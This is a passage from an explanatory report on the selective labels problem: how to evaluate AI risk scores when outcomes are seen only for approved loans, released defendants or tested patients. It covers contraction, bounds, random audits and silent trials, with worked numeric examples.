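An experiment could test this directly by having participants play loan officers and deliberately making some of the AI's scores too high. For each applicant, participants would see the AI's score and a clue the AI lacks, such as interview notes. As in the earlier loan example, the AI would score some applicants at 90% when only 72% of them would repay. A repaid loan would again earn 10 and a default would cost 40.

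One group would learn every applicant's outcome, and another would learn only the outcomes of the loans they made. Since the second group would also see fewer outcomes, a third group should see as many as the second, chosen at random. The table shows what each group would see for 100 applicants scored at 90%, if participants used the clue as well as the officer in that example used her interviews.

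| Feedback | Outcomes seen | Repaid | Defaulted | Visible repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every applicant | 100 | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| Random applicants | 60 | 43 | 17 | 72% |
| Approved applicants only | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |

If the second and third groups reached different conclusions about the AI, the number of outcomes could not be the reason.

Other participants should get a calibrated AI that gives the same applicants a score of 72%. If both groups approved the same people, participants who saw only the results of their own loans would find the overconfident score exactly right and the calibrated one 18 points too low. Those who treat the visible outcomes as representative of all applicants should therefore trust the worse AI more. With feedback on every applicant, they should prefer the calibrated one. People who see a score of 72% may lend to fewer applicants, so researchers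 would have to calculate the visible repayment rate separately for each participant.

To measure beliefs, the researchers could ask how many of 100 new applicants scored at 90% would repay if all of them got loans. The correct answer is 72. Someone who counts only the outcomes she saw (selection neglect) would say 90. Someone who remembers all 40 refused applicants as defaulters would say 54. The researchers would also need to ask separately about approved applicants, because 90% is the right answer for them. Participants could also rate how much they trust the AI and say where they think it goes wrong, as people did in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) after playing games with several AI advisers.

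Stated trust may not match what people do, so the experiment also needs to measure reliance. In a final round, everyone would decide on the same new applicants using only the AI's score, without the clue or any further outcomes. Lending breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. Participants who believe the 90% score will lend and lose an average of 4 per loan. Participants with the calibrated AI should refuse, but those who have seen 90% of such applicants repay may lend despite its score. In both cases the researchers could measure how much money the mistaken belief loses.

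The experiment would have to be long enough for people with full feedback to discover the error. With 30 applicants scored at 90%, they would see about eight defaults instead of the three the score implies. If the score were accurate, eight or more would occur less than 1% of the time. The group that saw outcomes only for its own loans would see about two defaults in 18 loans, as the score implies. The typical study in the reanalysis also has 30 cases, but they are spread across all of the AI's scores. An experiment with five different scores would need about 150 applicants to give people the same chance of discovering an error in each.

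## Pretrial release: estimating outcomes for people who were detained

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether to release the defendant or keep him in jail until trial. If she releases him, the court later learns whether he attended his hearings and whether the police arrested him again. If she detains him, he can't skip a hearing or commit a new offence outside jail, so the court never sees the outcome that a risk score is supposed to predict.

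Unlike a lender with a single loan officer, courts have many judges who hear similar cases, and some release far more defendants than others. Researchers have used these differences to estimate what would have happened if people detained by stricter judges had been released.

### What judges see and the data omit

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Fifty of them have family in the courtroom, and 5 of these would fail if released, meaning they would miss a hearing or be rearrested. Of the 50 who came alone, 25 would fail. The judge notices the families and releases only the defendants who have family there. The failure rate in the court's records is 10%, although it would be 30% if all 100 were released. As with the loan officer's interviews, a model that predicts 10% will look accurate when the court checks it against released defendants.

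*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection bias often don't work even if the data contain everything the judges saw. For example, if every judge detains people with a certain kind of record, there are no released defendants of that kind to reweight. The paper proposes using the judges' agreement as evidence about the missing outcomes, which helps only if the judges are right when they agree.

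### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to compare a model with judges without guessing what detained people would have done. Their method, contraction, starts with the people a lenient judge released and shrinks that group until the release rate matches a stricter judge's.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 fail. A researcher ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the model's risk score and removes the 200 with the highest scores. That leaves 700, the same number as the strict judge released. She then counts the failures among those 700 in the court's records. If 90 of the 200 people she removed had failed, 90 failures remain.

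| Per 1,000 defendants | Released | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the model's 200 riskiest | 700 | 90 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 105 |

At the same release rate, the model's choices lead to 15 fewer failures than the strict judge's. Every outcome in this comparison was observed, because the researcher only removes people from the released group and never needs an outcome for someone who stayed in jail. The method can therefore work even when judges rely on information missing from the data. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried it on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance.

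Contraction requires the court to assign cases to judges as if at random. If the strict judge works the shift with the most serious arrests, her 105 failures may reflect harder cases rather than worse judgment. Contraction also requires a sufficiently lenient judge, because the researcher can't test the model at a release rate above that of the most lenient judge, which is 90% here.

The lenient judge also needs a large caseload. If the model and the strict judge were equally good and had 1,000 cases each, a gap of 15 or more failures in either direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 cases each and the same percentages, the equivalent gap of 150 or more would very rarely arise by chance.

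The 90 failures result from the lenient judge's and the model's decisions combined, because the 100 people she detained stay in jail whatever the model predicts. Working alone, the model would detain the 300 defendants it rates riskiest. Suppose 70 of them are among the 100 she detained. The other 230 are the 200 the researcher has already removed and 30 more people she released, of whom, say, 9 failed. The model would then release 670 of the people she released, with 81 failures, and 30 of the people she detained. Nobody knows how those 30 detained people would have behaved, so the total could be anything from 81 to 111 failures. If at least 24 of them would have failed, the model has no advantage over the strict judge. The more lenient the judge, the fewer people there are whom she detained but the model would release.

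Contraction also uses only the order of the scores, so a model can do well in this comparison and still be badly calibrated.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the earlier approaches as largely heuristic and gives the idea a more formal basis. It treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Judges must differ in whom they release, even among defendants with the same recorded features. Their assignment must be unrelated to anything the records omit. And a judge must affect the outcome only through the decision to release or detain. This last condition would fail if lenient judges also had the court text defendants before each hearing, because fewer of their defendants would forget to come. The paper examines when, under these conditions,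 the data determine a model's error rate exactly and when they determine only a range.

### The New York City study

The best-known application to bail is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They used a large set of cases heard in New York City from 2008 to 2013 and trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The model had only information available to the judge at the bail hearing. To compare the model with the judges, they relied partly on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency.

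In one simulation, releasing defendants according to the model's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

Unlike contraction, these estimates depend on outcomes that nobody has seen. To keep the jail population the same size but change who is in it, a court has to release some people whom judges had detained. The simulation therefore has to estimate how those people would behave from the outcomes of released defendants. If judges detained them for good reasons that were not recorded, the true gains would be smaller than estimated.

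Another objection is that judges may not be trying to minimize missed hearings. A judge who thinks a man will attack his former partner may detain him even though he is likely to appear in court, and by her own standard this is not a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues raised this problem and mentioned violent crime and racial inequity as other possible concerns. In their results, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and a court could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for the aims they measured, but a judge may also care about whether a defendant will lose his job or has children at home, which the comparison does not take into account.

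Comparing judges and the model at the same release rate removes the effect of disagreement about how many people to detain. If a judge overrules a risk score only because she thinks the court should detain fewer people in general, she and the model will have the same failure rate once their release rates match. If their failure rates still differ, they disagree about which people to detain.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan later studied New York judges with a method for detecting mistakes in prediction. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic errors about the risk of misconduct given a defendant's characteristics. This supports the claim that some judges misjudge risk, but most could still predict well and differ from the model because they have other aims or better information.

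### The range that the visible outcomes allow

Contraction and the New York study were designed to compare a model with judges. Checking whether outcomes given a score of 90% happen 90% of the time can start with a simpler method, bounds, which economists have long used. Bounds are the lowest and highest values compatible with the data without any assumption about the missing outcomes.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 defendants a 90% chance of success, meaning that they return to court without a new arrest. Judges release 600 of them, and 540 succeed. These are the same figures as in the loan example, so the true success rate is again between 54%, if all 400 detained defendants would have failed, and 94%, if all of them would have succeeded. In general, if judges release a share π of the defendants and a share p of those released succeed,

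πp ≤ true rate ≤ πp + (1 − π).

The score looks perfectly calibrated on released defendants, but across all defendants it could be anywhere from 4 points too low to 36 points too high. The width of this 40-point range is 1 − π, the share of defendants whose outcomes are missing, so collecting more cases in the same way would not narrow it.

The judges' differences can narrow it. Suppose the 1,000 defendants went at random to five judges, 200 to each.

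| Judge | Released | Succeeded | Observed success rate | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 153 | 85% | 76.5% to 86.5% |
| B | 140 | 126 | 90% | 63% to 93% |
| C | 110 | 101 | 92% | 50.5% to 95.5% |
| D | 90 | 84 | 93% | 42% to 97% |
| E | 80 | 76 | 95% | 38% to 98% |

Because the assignment was random, the true success rate should be the same for all five groups, apart from chance. It therefore has to lie within all five ranges, between 76.5% and 86.5%. The score of 90% is too high, even though it matches the five judges' combined record of 540 successes among 600 releases.

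With only 200 cases per judge, the conclusion isn't certain. Even if every defendant whom Judge A detained would have succeeded, her group would have 27 failures, whereas an accurate score of 90% implies 20. If the score were accurate, chance would still produce 27 or more failures about 7% of the time. With 2,000 cases per judge and the same percentages, there would be 270 failures instead of 200, and chance would almost never produce that many.

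Economists studying bail in New York have extrapolated from such differences to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone. Judge A released 40 more defendants than Judge B and had 13 more failures, so about a third of the additional people she released failed. If the 20 people she detained would have failed at the same rate, releasing them would add 6 or 7 failures, and the true success rate would be about 83%. This estimate is more useful to a court than a range, but it assumes that the failure rate stays the same for the last 20 people. If they were the most dangerous people in the group, the true success rate would be closer to 76.5%.

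### How much an assumption narrows the range

An organisation that has only one decision-maker, or that doesn't assign cases at random, has to narrow the range by making an assumption. *Hidden Tails* assumes a limit on how much hidden cases can differ from visible ones, set by a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1. Among cases with the same recorded features, the odds of the outcome in hidden cases can be at most Γ times the odds in visible cases, and at least the visible odds divided by Γ.

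In the example above, the 600 released defendants have odds of success of 9 to 1. If Γ is 2, the odds for the 400 detained defendants are between 4.5 to 1 and 18 to 1, so between 82% and 95% of them would succeed. The table shows the result for several values of Γ and treats all 1,000 files as alike.

| Γ | Success rate if the detained were released | True rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
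| 2 | 82% to 95% | 87% to 92% |
| 5 | 64% to 98% | 80% to 93% |
| 11 | 45% to 99% | 72% to 94% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 54% to 94% |

In the loan example, 180 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, so their odds of repaying were one-eleventh of the borrowers' odds. An analyst who thought Γ = 5 was generous would have reported an overall repayment rate between 80% and 93%, but the true rate was 72%. The analyst cannot determine the right Γ from the lender's records, and under the paper's method must choose it from outside knowledge and state it.

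When Γ is 1, hidden and visible cases with the same recorded features have the same chance of success. This assumption, called missing at random, gives a single answer instead of a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* combines it with overlap, which requires every kind of defendant to have some chance of release. The judge who noticed families in the courtroom violates the missing-at-random assumption, and overlap fails if every judge detains everyone with a certain record.

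The paper by Liu, Molinari and Velez is about the trade-off among accuracy for each of two groups of people and equal treatment between them. The frontier consists of the best achievable combinations, where improving on one of these requires giving up some of another. A regulator may want to know whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier, because US employment law can make a hiring procedure unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well. With both assumptions, the data determine the frontier. Without them, the data generally determine only a range of possible frontiers, though that is sometimes enough to tell whether the algorithm is on the frontier.

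Suppose an algorithm labels a certain kind of defendant "will fail". Judges released 900 of 1,000 such people, and 90 of those released failed. The label is wrong for at least 810 of the 1,000, whatever the 100 detained people would have done. The opposite label is wrong for at most 190, so switching improves accuracy regardless of the missing outcomes. If the switch affects the same share of both groups being compared for fairness, it also leaves the gap between the shares labelled "will fail" unchanged. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by such classification errors and fairness by that gap. They show how to construct a better alternative of this kind whenever no set of missing outcomes could put the existing algorithm on the accuracy-fairness frontier.

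### Large errors among the hidden cases

An average can also hide a small group of cases where the model is badly wrong. *Hidden Tails* therefore bounds the average error in the worst part of the population, such as the worst 5% of cases. It calls this quantity conditional value-at-risk, a term from finance.

In one of the paper's examples, the records aren't enough to determine which of two models is better. To apply this to 1,000 cases, suppose 250 have recorded outcomes, half "yes" and half "no". One model always predicts "yes" and the other always predicts "no", so each is wrong in 125 of the recorded cases. If all 750 hidden outcomes are "no", the model that always predicts "no" is wrong in 125 of the 1,000 cases, which gives it an error rate of 25% in its worst 500. The other model is wrong in 875 cases, so its error rate in its worst 500 is 100%. If all the hidden outcomes are "yes",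 these results are swapped.

A limit on Γ can rule out such extremes, and the range may then be narrow enough to make a decision. If a hospital can accept an average error of 0.3 in the worst cases and that error is at most 0.25, it can use the model without knowing the exact figure. When the range is too wide, someone has to find more outcomes. This is impossible for detained defendants, but a hospital may be able to trace patients who went elsewhere for further care.

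Mansouri's paper derives which outcomes to recover first for a given budget. A hidden outcome is worth more if the allowed range for its probability is wide and if learning it would greatly change the measured error, and worth less if it is expensive to obtain. Mansouri tested this ordering by hiding some of the outcomes in a set of loans whose repayment was known. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in the recommended order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% when he recovered them at random. The test used only loans that a lender had made, so it shows that the ordering is efficient but not whether refused applicants would have repaid.

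### What an organisation could tell its staff

The simple bounds are the easiest of these methods to use. For each score, a court or a bank needs to count only the cases that received it, the cases among those that staff approved, and the approved cases that turned out well. A court could then show a judge that, of 1,000 defendants scored at 90%, her colleagues released 600, of whom 540 succeeded, and that between 540 and 940 would have succeeded if the court had released all 1,000. This range accounts for the 400 detained defendants without implying that they would all have failed.

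If the organisation assigns files to staff at random, it can replace that range with the narrower one from its most lenient decision-makers. The narrower range would often be the best information available from ordinary records, because it relies on real outcomes and could have shown that the score in the example was overconfident. The organisation would need enough cases at each score, and it would have to check that lenient staff don't also treat the people they approve differently from how other staff do.

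A range based on Γ needs more explanation. A bank might tell its officers that the true repayment rate is between 87% and 92% if refused applicants' odds of repaying are within a factor of two of borrowers' odds. An officer who remembers only the two percentages will be more confident than the evidence justifies. Showing the results for several values of Γ would make the assumption harder to miss. Reject inference, which corrects for refused applicants, also depends on an assumption, but readers can't see it in the single figure the method usually produces.

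Contraction is better suited to managers deciding whether a model should replace or assist their staff. It can show that a model would lead to fewer failures at a given release rate, but a judge who sees a score of 90% can't learn from that result how many of 100 defendants with that score would succeed.

All of these methods work poorly for scores at which nearly everyone gets the same decision. Suppose even the most lenient judge releases only 10 of 200 defendants scored at 40%, and 5 of those 10 succeed. The true success rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%. To narrow that range without further assumptions, the court would have to release some of these defendants at random.

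## Random approvals and audits: observing some rejected cases

A lender can lend to a few applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. If it picks them at random, their repayment represents how the other refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender no longer has to assume how refused applicants differ from approved ones. However, it has to make some loans that it expects to go bad.

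### Twenty loans from the refused pile

In the original loan example, an AI scored 1,000 applicants at 90%. The officer approved 600 of them, and 540 repaid. Of the 400 she refused, 180 would have repaid, but the lender doesn't know this. Suppose it draws 20 of the 400 by lot and lends to them on the usual terms. On average, 9 repay and 11 default. Each of the 20 represents 20 refused applicants, so the lender counts 9 × 20 = 180 repayments and 11 × 20 = 220 defaults. Adding the officer's own loans gives

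(540 + 180) / 1,000 = 72%,

which is the true repayment rate. This is the correction that Begg and Greenes applied to medical tests. If the lender forgot the weights and simply pooled all 620 loans, it would find that 549 were repaid, or 89%, and the score of 90% would still look right.

The draw also has to be random. If the officer instead picked the 20 people she had found hardest to refuse, 14 of them might repay. The estimate would then be 82%, just above the break-even rate of 80%, and the lender might decide it could do without her interviews.

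Each extra repayment among the 20 raises the estimate by two points. By chance, the sample might contain as few as 5 repayments or as many as 13, which would give estimates of 64% or 80%. Despite this wide range, the sample is enough to reject the AI's score. If 90% of the refused applicants would repay, fewer than one in a million random samples of 20 would contain 9 or fewer repayments.

With a gain of 10 from a repaid loan and a loss of 40 from a default, each random loan loses 17.5 on average.

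| Refused applicants who get loans | Expected cost | Range of the estimate in about 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 350 | 64% to 80% |
| 50 | 875 | 67% to 77% |
| 100 | 1,750 | 69% to 75% |
| 200 | 3,500 | 70% to 74% |

The officer's 600 loans earned 3,000, so the smallest audit costs about an eighth of the profit. But a lender that trusted the score and stopped interviewing would have lost 4,000 on the next 1,000 applicants. The audit also shows how much the interviews help, since 90% of the people she approved repaid and only about 45% of those she refused would have.

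The lender can cut the cost by sampling borderline cases more heavily. Suppose the officer marked 100 of her 400 refusals as borderline. Of these applicants, 75 would repay, compared with 105 of the other 300. The lender approves one in ten of the borderline group and one in thirty of the rest, which again makes 20 loans, and weights the results by 10 and 30. The expected cost falls to 250. The estimate becomes slightly less certain because each loan in the second group now represents 30 applicants.

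Real audits can cost much more. The lender Monedo approved 1,967 borrowers at random. About 530 more of them fell at least three months behind on payments than would have among the same number of its ordinary borrowers.

### Fifty medical students

In 1979, state legislators required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 extra students at short notice, and it filled the places with applicants it had already rejected. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) describe the case in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, citing a 1987 study by DeVaul and colleagues. The school had rejected the 50 largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews, in which interviewers could ask whatever they liked. By the end of medical school and one postgraduate year, they did not differ meaningfully in attrition, academic performance, clinical performance or honours from the students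 the school had first accepted.

However, the students admitted after the legislature's order were not chosen at random. If the school chose the most promising of the people it had rejected, the rest might have done worse. Its teachers may also have helped weaker students catch up. And a group of 50 can reveal only fairly large differences. If 10% of ordinary students drop out and the true rate among the 50 were 15%, there would still be more than a one-in-five chance that five or fewer of them dropped out, making the two groups look alike. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the interviews had separated good future doctors from bad ones.

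### Why a learner who never explores can stay wrong

Learning theorists call this kind of problem apple tasting. Someone sorting apples learns whether one is good only by biting into it, and she throws away the ones she expects to be bad. She therefore discovers her mistake when she bites into a bad apple, but not when she throws away a good one.

Suppose a lender tries a new type of applicant, of whom 90% would repay, and stops lending to them if the share of loans repaid falls below 80%. Any default among the first four loans would make it stop, which happens 34% of the time. Later defaults can also make it stop, and in total it permanently stops lending to these applicants in about 44% of cases, although each loan would have earned it 5 on average. If it instead kept lending to one in 20 of them, the next 1,000 applicants would produce another 50 loans, which would probably show that stopping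 was a mistake. If only 70% of the applicants would repay, the lender would lose about 250 on those 50 loans.

Random tests would also help the supervising doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model. At 30% prevalence, she never settles on the belief that the machine is better, even when it is. Her belief would drift towards the truth if she also biopsied a random 8% of the patients it didn't flag (the exact threshold is a little over 7%) and updated on those results as she does on the others. At 70% prevalence, she would need to test about 14% of unflagged patients to be sure of rejecting the worse machine.

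A learner can also abstain on doubtful cases. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) study a learner that can answer yes, answer no or abstain, while an adversary may plant any number of misleading cases among the ordinary ones. The learner is penalized for each wrong answer and for each abstention on an ordinary case, but not for abstaining on planted cases.

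For a broad class of problems, Yu and Blanchard give a method that keeps both wrong answers and needless abstentions to the order of T^(3/4) over T cases. Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, that means 1,000 errors of each kind in 10,000 cases and a million in 100 million, so each error rate falls from 10% to 1%. They prove nearly the same guarantees for a censored version, where the learner sees the right answer only when it doesn't abstain. But even with full feedback, for any α between 0 and 1, some sequences force every learner to make on the order of T^α wrong answers or T^(1−α) needless abstentions.

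Their result is too optimistic for a lender. They assume that a fixed rule determines every answer, but one applicant may repay while another with an identical file defaults. Their learner also finds out the right answer after saying "no", whereas a lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Retraining on accepted cases

A lender that retrains its AI on each new batch of loans has the apple taster's problem in every round. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that one round of retraining on accepted cases can move a model as far from the right one as its settings allow. The proof uses their invented market, where the retrained model wrongly rejects the nine-tenths of applicants who lack a certain feature. The result holds even if applicants don't change their behaviour in response to the model.

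Random approvals can repair this if the lender weights them. Suppose it lends to a random 5% of the people it refuses, all of whom repay. If the lender trains the model on these loans without weights, the model still gives people without the feature a 31% chance of repaying, because the sample contains only 45 of them for every 100 borrowers with the feature. The lender's threshold is 50%, so it keeps refusing them. If each random loan counts 20 times, the 45 become 900, as in the population. The model then gives everyone a 50% chance, which is the best it can do with its single adjustable number, and the lender approves them all.

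In a lending market simulated by Valdrighi and colleagues, training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds worked almost exactly as badly as training on those from the latest round alone. A correction that assumes every applicant has some chance of approval gave very inaccurate results, perhaps because a strict cutoff gives refused applicants no chance. Approving some applicants at random would make that assumption true.

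Their own method also benefits from random approvals. It needs a limit on how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, and a lender with a strict cutoff can't learn this limit from accepted applicants alone. In the simulation, the correct limit was 0.15. Estimates from randomly accepted applicants, which are designed to err high, averaged 0.46 with 200 applicants, 0.29 with 2,000 and 0.21 with 10,000. The estimate from 2,000 was nearly twice the correct value, but using it raised the model's average loss by only 0.001, from 0.336. A modest random sample may therefore be enough to make the method usable, although the same error could matter more in a real market than in a simulation with two features.

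### Accidental experiments

Human decisions already contain some randomness. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) cites evidence that the weather, sports results and stock prices affect people's judgments, and argues that inconsistent decisions act as unplanned experiments. An AI trained on these decisions can sometimes correct the bias of the people who made them.

In his model, a screener repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate for a job test. Suppose 80% of the stronger type would pass and 40% of the weaker type would, but she is biased towards the weaker type. Engineers then train an AI on data that show only whether each candidate both took the test and passed, so a candidate who never took it looks the same as one who failed.

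If the screener picks the stronger type 40% of the time, the data include passes for 32% of the stronger candidates (0.4 × 0.8) and 24% of the weaker ones (0.6 × 0.4). The AI learns to choose the stronger type every time, and the pass rate rises from 56% to 80%. If she picks the stronger type only 20% of the time, the figures are 16% and 32%. The AI then copies her bias and always chooses the weaker type. The pass rate falls from 48% to 40% because the AI never picks the stronger type, as she sometimes did.

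In general, the AI corrects the bias if the screener picks the stronger type with probability above p₀/(p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the pass rates of the stronger and weaker types. The threshold here is one third, but it would be one ninth if only 10% of the weaker type would pass, so correcting a larger mistake takes less noise. Cowgill infers that data from experts may be worse for training than data from less consistent people.

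The threshold arises because the engineers treat untested candidates as failures. If they also knew who had taken the test, they could compare pass rates among tested candidates. With enough cases, these rates would approach 80% and 40%, even if she rarely picked the stronger type.

A more serious limitation is that the noise must be unrelated to how good the candidate is. Our loan officer departs from the AI's score because of what she learns in interviews, so her exceptions are a poor substitute for random approvals. Differences between decision-makers are more promising if cases are assigned to them at random, and contraction and the narrower bounds for judges both rely on that random assignment. Cowgill also points out that accidental experiments are inefficient and badly targeted, and that deliberate ones use data far better, although people sometimes regard them as taboo or unethical.

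### Who bears the cost

The lender's figure of 350 does not include the harm to the 11 borrowers who default. They may end up with debts, fees and a damaged credit record because of a loan the lender expected them not to repay. The borrowers did apply for the loans, and the 9 who repay get credit they would otherwise have been denied. Some countries, though, forbid lending to people the lender judges unable to repay. A lender could offer smaller loans to limit the damage, but a borrower who can repay 500 may not be able to repay 5,000, so the audit would not measure how often borrowers repay full-sized loans.

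The case for a lottery is weaker when other people bear the risk. If a court releases defendants at random, the possible victims have not agreed to take part. An invasive heart test on a patient who seems well exposes her to harm for the benefit of later patients, so a hospital would need her informed consent. Patients who consent may differ from those who decline, in which case the results would still suffer from selection bias, though less severely. A safer scheme would randomize only the cases where experts disagree. Cases that experts agree to refuse would then stay unobserved, so the scheme would miss any serious errors the experts share about them.

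One reply to the charge of unfairness is that applicants already face a lottery if their result depends on an officer's mood or on which officer reads their file. A deliberate lottery at least has known odds. But people may object more to a bank that draws lots than to one whose officers are inconsistent.

Audits need many cases when the outcome is rare. If one unflagged patient in 1,000 is ill, a hospital that tests 1,000 of them at random has a 37% chance of finding no illness. An audit of 300 cases that finds none is still compatible with a miss rate of about 1%, which could mean many missed patients in a large hospital.

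When loans take years to repay, the lender may have replaced its AI by the time the audit is complete. If the lender kept the applications, it can still run the new AI on them and compare the scores with the outcomes. A random sample suits this purpose particularly well, because it represents the applicants of its time whichever AI was in use. It won't represent later applicants if the economy changes or people learn how to present themselves to the AI, so a small continuing audit is safer than a single large one.

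### Follow-up records, second readers and silent trials

Following up rejected cases elsewhere costs much less than acting on them. In *Validity Of Admissions Measures in Predicting Performance Outcomes*, Kulatunga-Moruzi and Norman compared applicants McMaster University had accepted with applicants it had not, because studies of admitted students alone can't show how the others would have fared. Milstein and colleagues (1981) compared 24 applicants whom Yale's medical school had accepted but who went elsewhere with 27 it had rejected after an interview. Yale's decisions had no relationship with later examination scores or deans' evaluations, and differences in teaching could not explain this because both groups attended the same medical schools. But the groups were small, and the 27 may have been better than Yale's other rejected applicants, since another medical school had accepted each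 of them.

A second reader can review a random sample of refused files without seeing the first decision or the AI's score. This can catch oversights at little expense and without putting anyone at risk. But it produces another opinion, not an outcome, and two officers who share a prejudice will agree. The experts who reviewed the cardiac arrest patients in Elmer and colleagues' study often disagreed about who might have recovered, and further review could not have settled it. Second readings are most useful for deciding which cases to check properly, as long as the organisation also checks some that the second reader would not have chosen.

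In a silent trial, an organisation records the AI's scores but hides them from the people making decisions. The scores can't influence who gets a test or treatment, so some outcomes become visible that would be missing if staff followed the AI. In the earlier example, the AI flags 60 of 100 ill patients. Suppose doctors in a silent trial test whomever they suspect, and this includes 70% of the ill patients the AI flagged and 70% of those it missed. They find 42 flagged patients and 28 missed ones, which gives the correct sensitivity of 60% (42 of 70).

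The estimate is too high if doctors notice the same signs the AI uses. They might test 55 of the 60 flagged patients and only 15 of the 40 others, and the AI would then appear to detect 79% of illness. Hiding the scores does not reveal ill patients whom both the doctors and the AI missed. It does prevent alarms from triggering treatment that makes them look false, although patients still receive the care their doctors would have given anyway. A hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if a hidden score suggests a patient is in immediate danger. Intervening protects the patient but brings back some of the selection.

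A lender could combine these methods by running the AI silently at first, while a loan officer makes the decisions, and adding a small random audit of the applicants she refuses. Her approvals would provide outcomes at both low and high scores, and the audit would correct for the influence of her interviews on whom she approved.

### Whether audit results change people's minds

The lender learns from the audit that the score should be 72%, but its officers may still trust the AI because of the loans they remember. The evidence on this is indirect. Dana and colleagues had 76 students interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for a semester. Before predicting, participants learned the student's earlier grade average and were told that it was the best single statistical predictor at their university. Their predictions had a correlation of only .31 with the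 actual grades of the students they interviewed, though they could have reached .65 by copying the earlier average. For students they had not interviewed, their predictions had a correlation of .61.

Some interviewees had secretly given essentially random answers in the second half of the interview, and participants found these interviews just as informative as the honest ones. Telling people which evidence was best did not stop them from giving weight to worse evidence. Dana and colleagues also cite research in which human resources executives kept trusting unstructured interviews even when they knew the evidence favoured structured methods.

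Participants in that experiment heard a general finding, whereas an audit produces results for particular people, which might be more persuasive. An officer who refused an applicant and later learns that he repaid can remember that outcome instead of the default she expected. In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, feedback on every question led people to choose the more accurate adviser. But Enke's participants learned the true answer after each of six practice tasks and kept neglecting the missing numbers, so people may need an explanation of where the error came from as well as the outcomes.

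The officer could also wrongly conclude from 9 repayments in 20 that she has been too strict, if she had assumed that everyone she refused would default. A repayment rate of 45% is far below the 80% at which lending breaks even, so she was right to refuse these applicants as a group. The lender should therefore show her the break-even rate next to the result.

The loan-officer experiment proposed earlier could test all this by adding a group that sees the outcomes of its own loans and of 20 randomly chosen refused applicants, with a note that each of the 20 stands for 20 others. If this group still said that 90 of 100 new applicants would repay, lenders would do better to correct the score on the screen. The screen would have to show two figures, 72% for an applicant the officer has not yet interviewed and 90% for one she has decided to approve.
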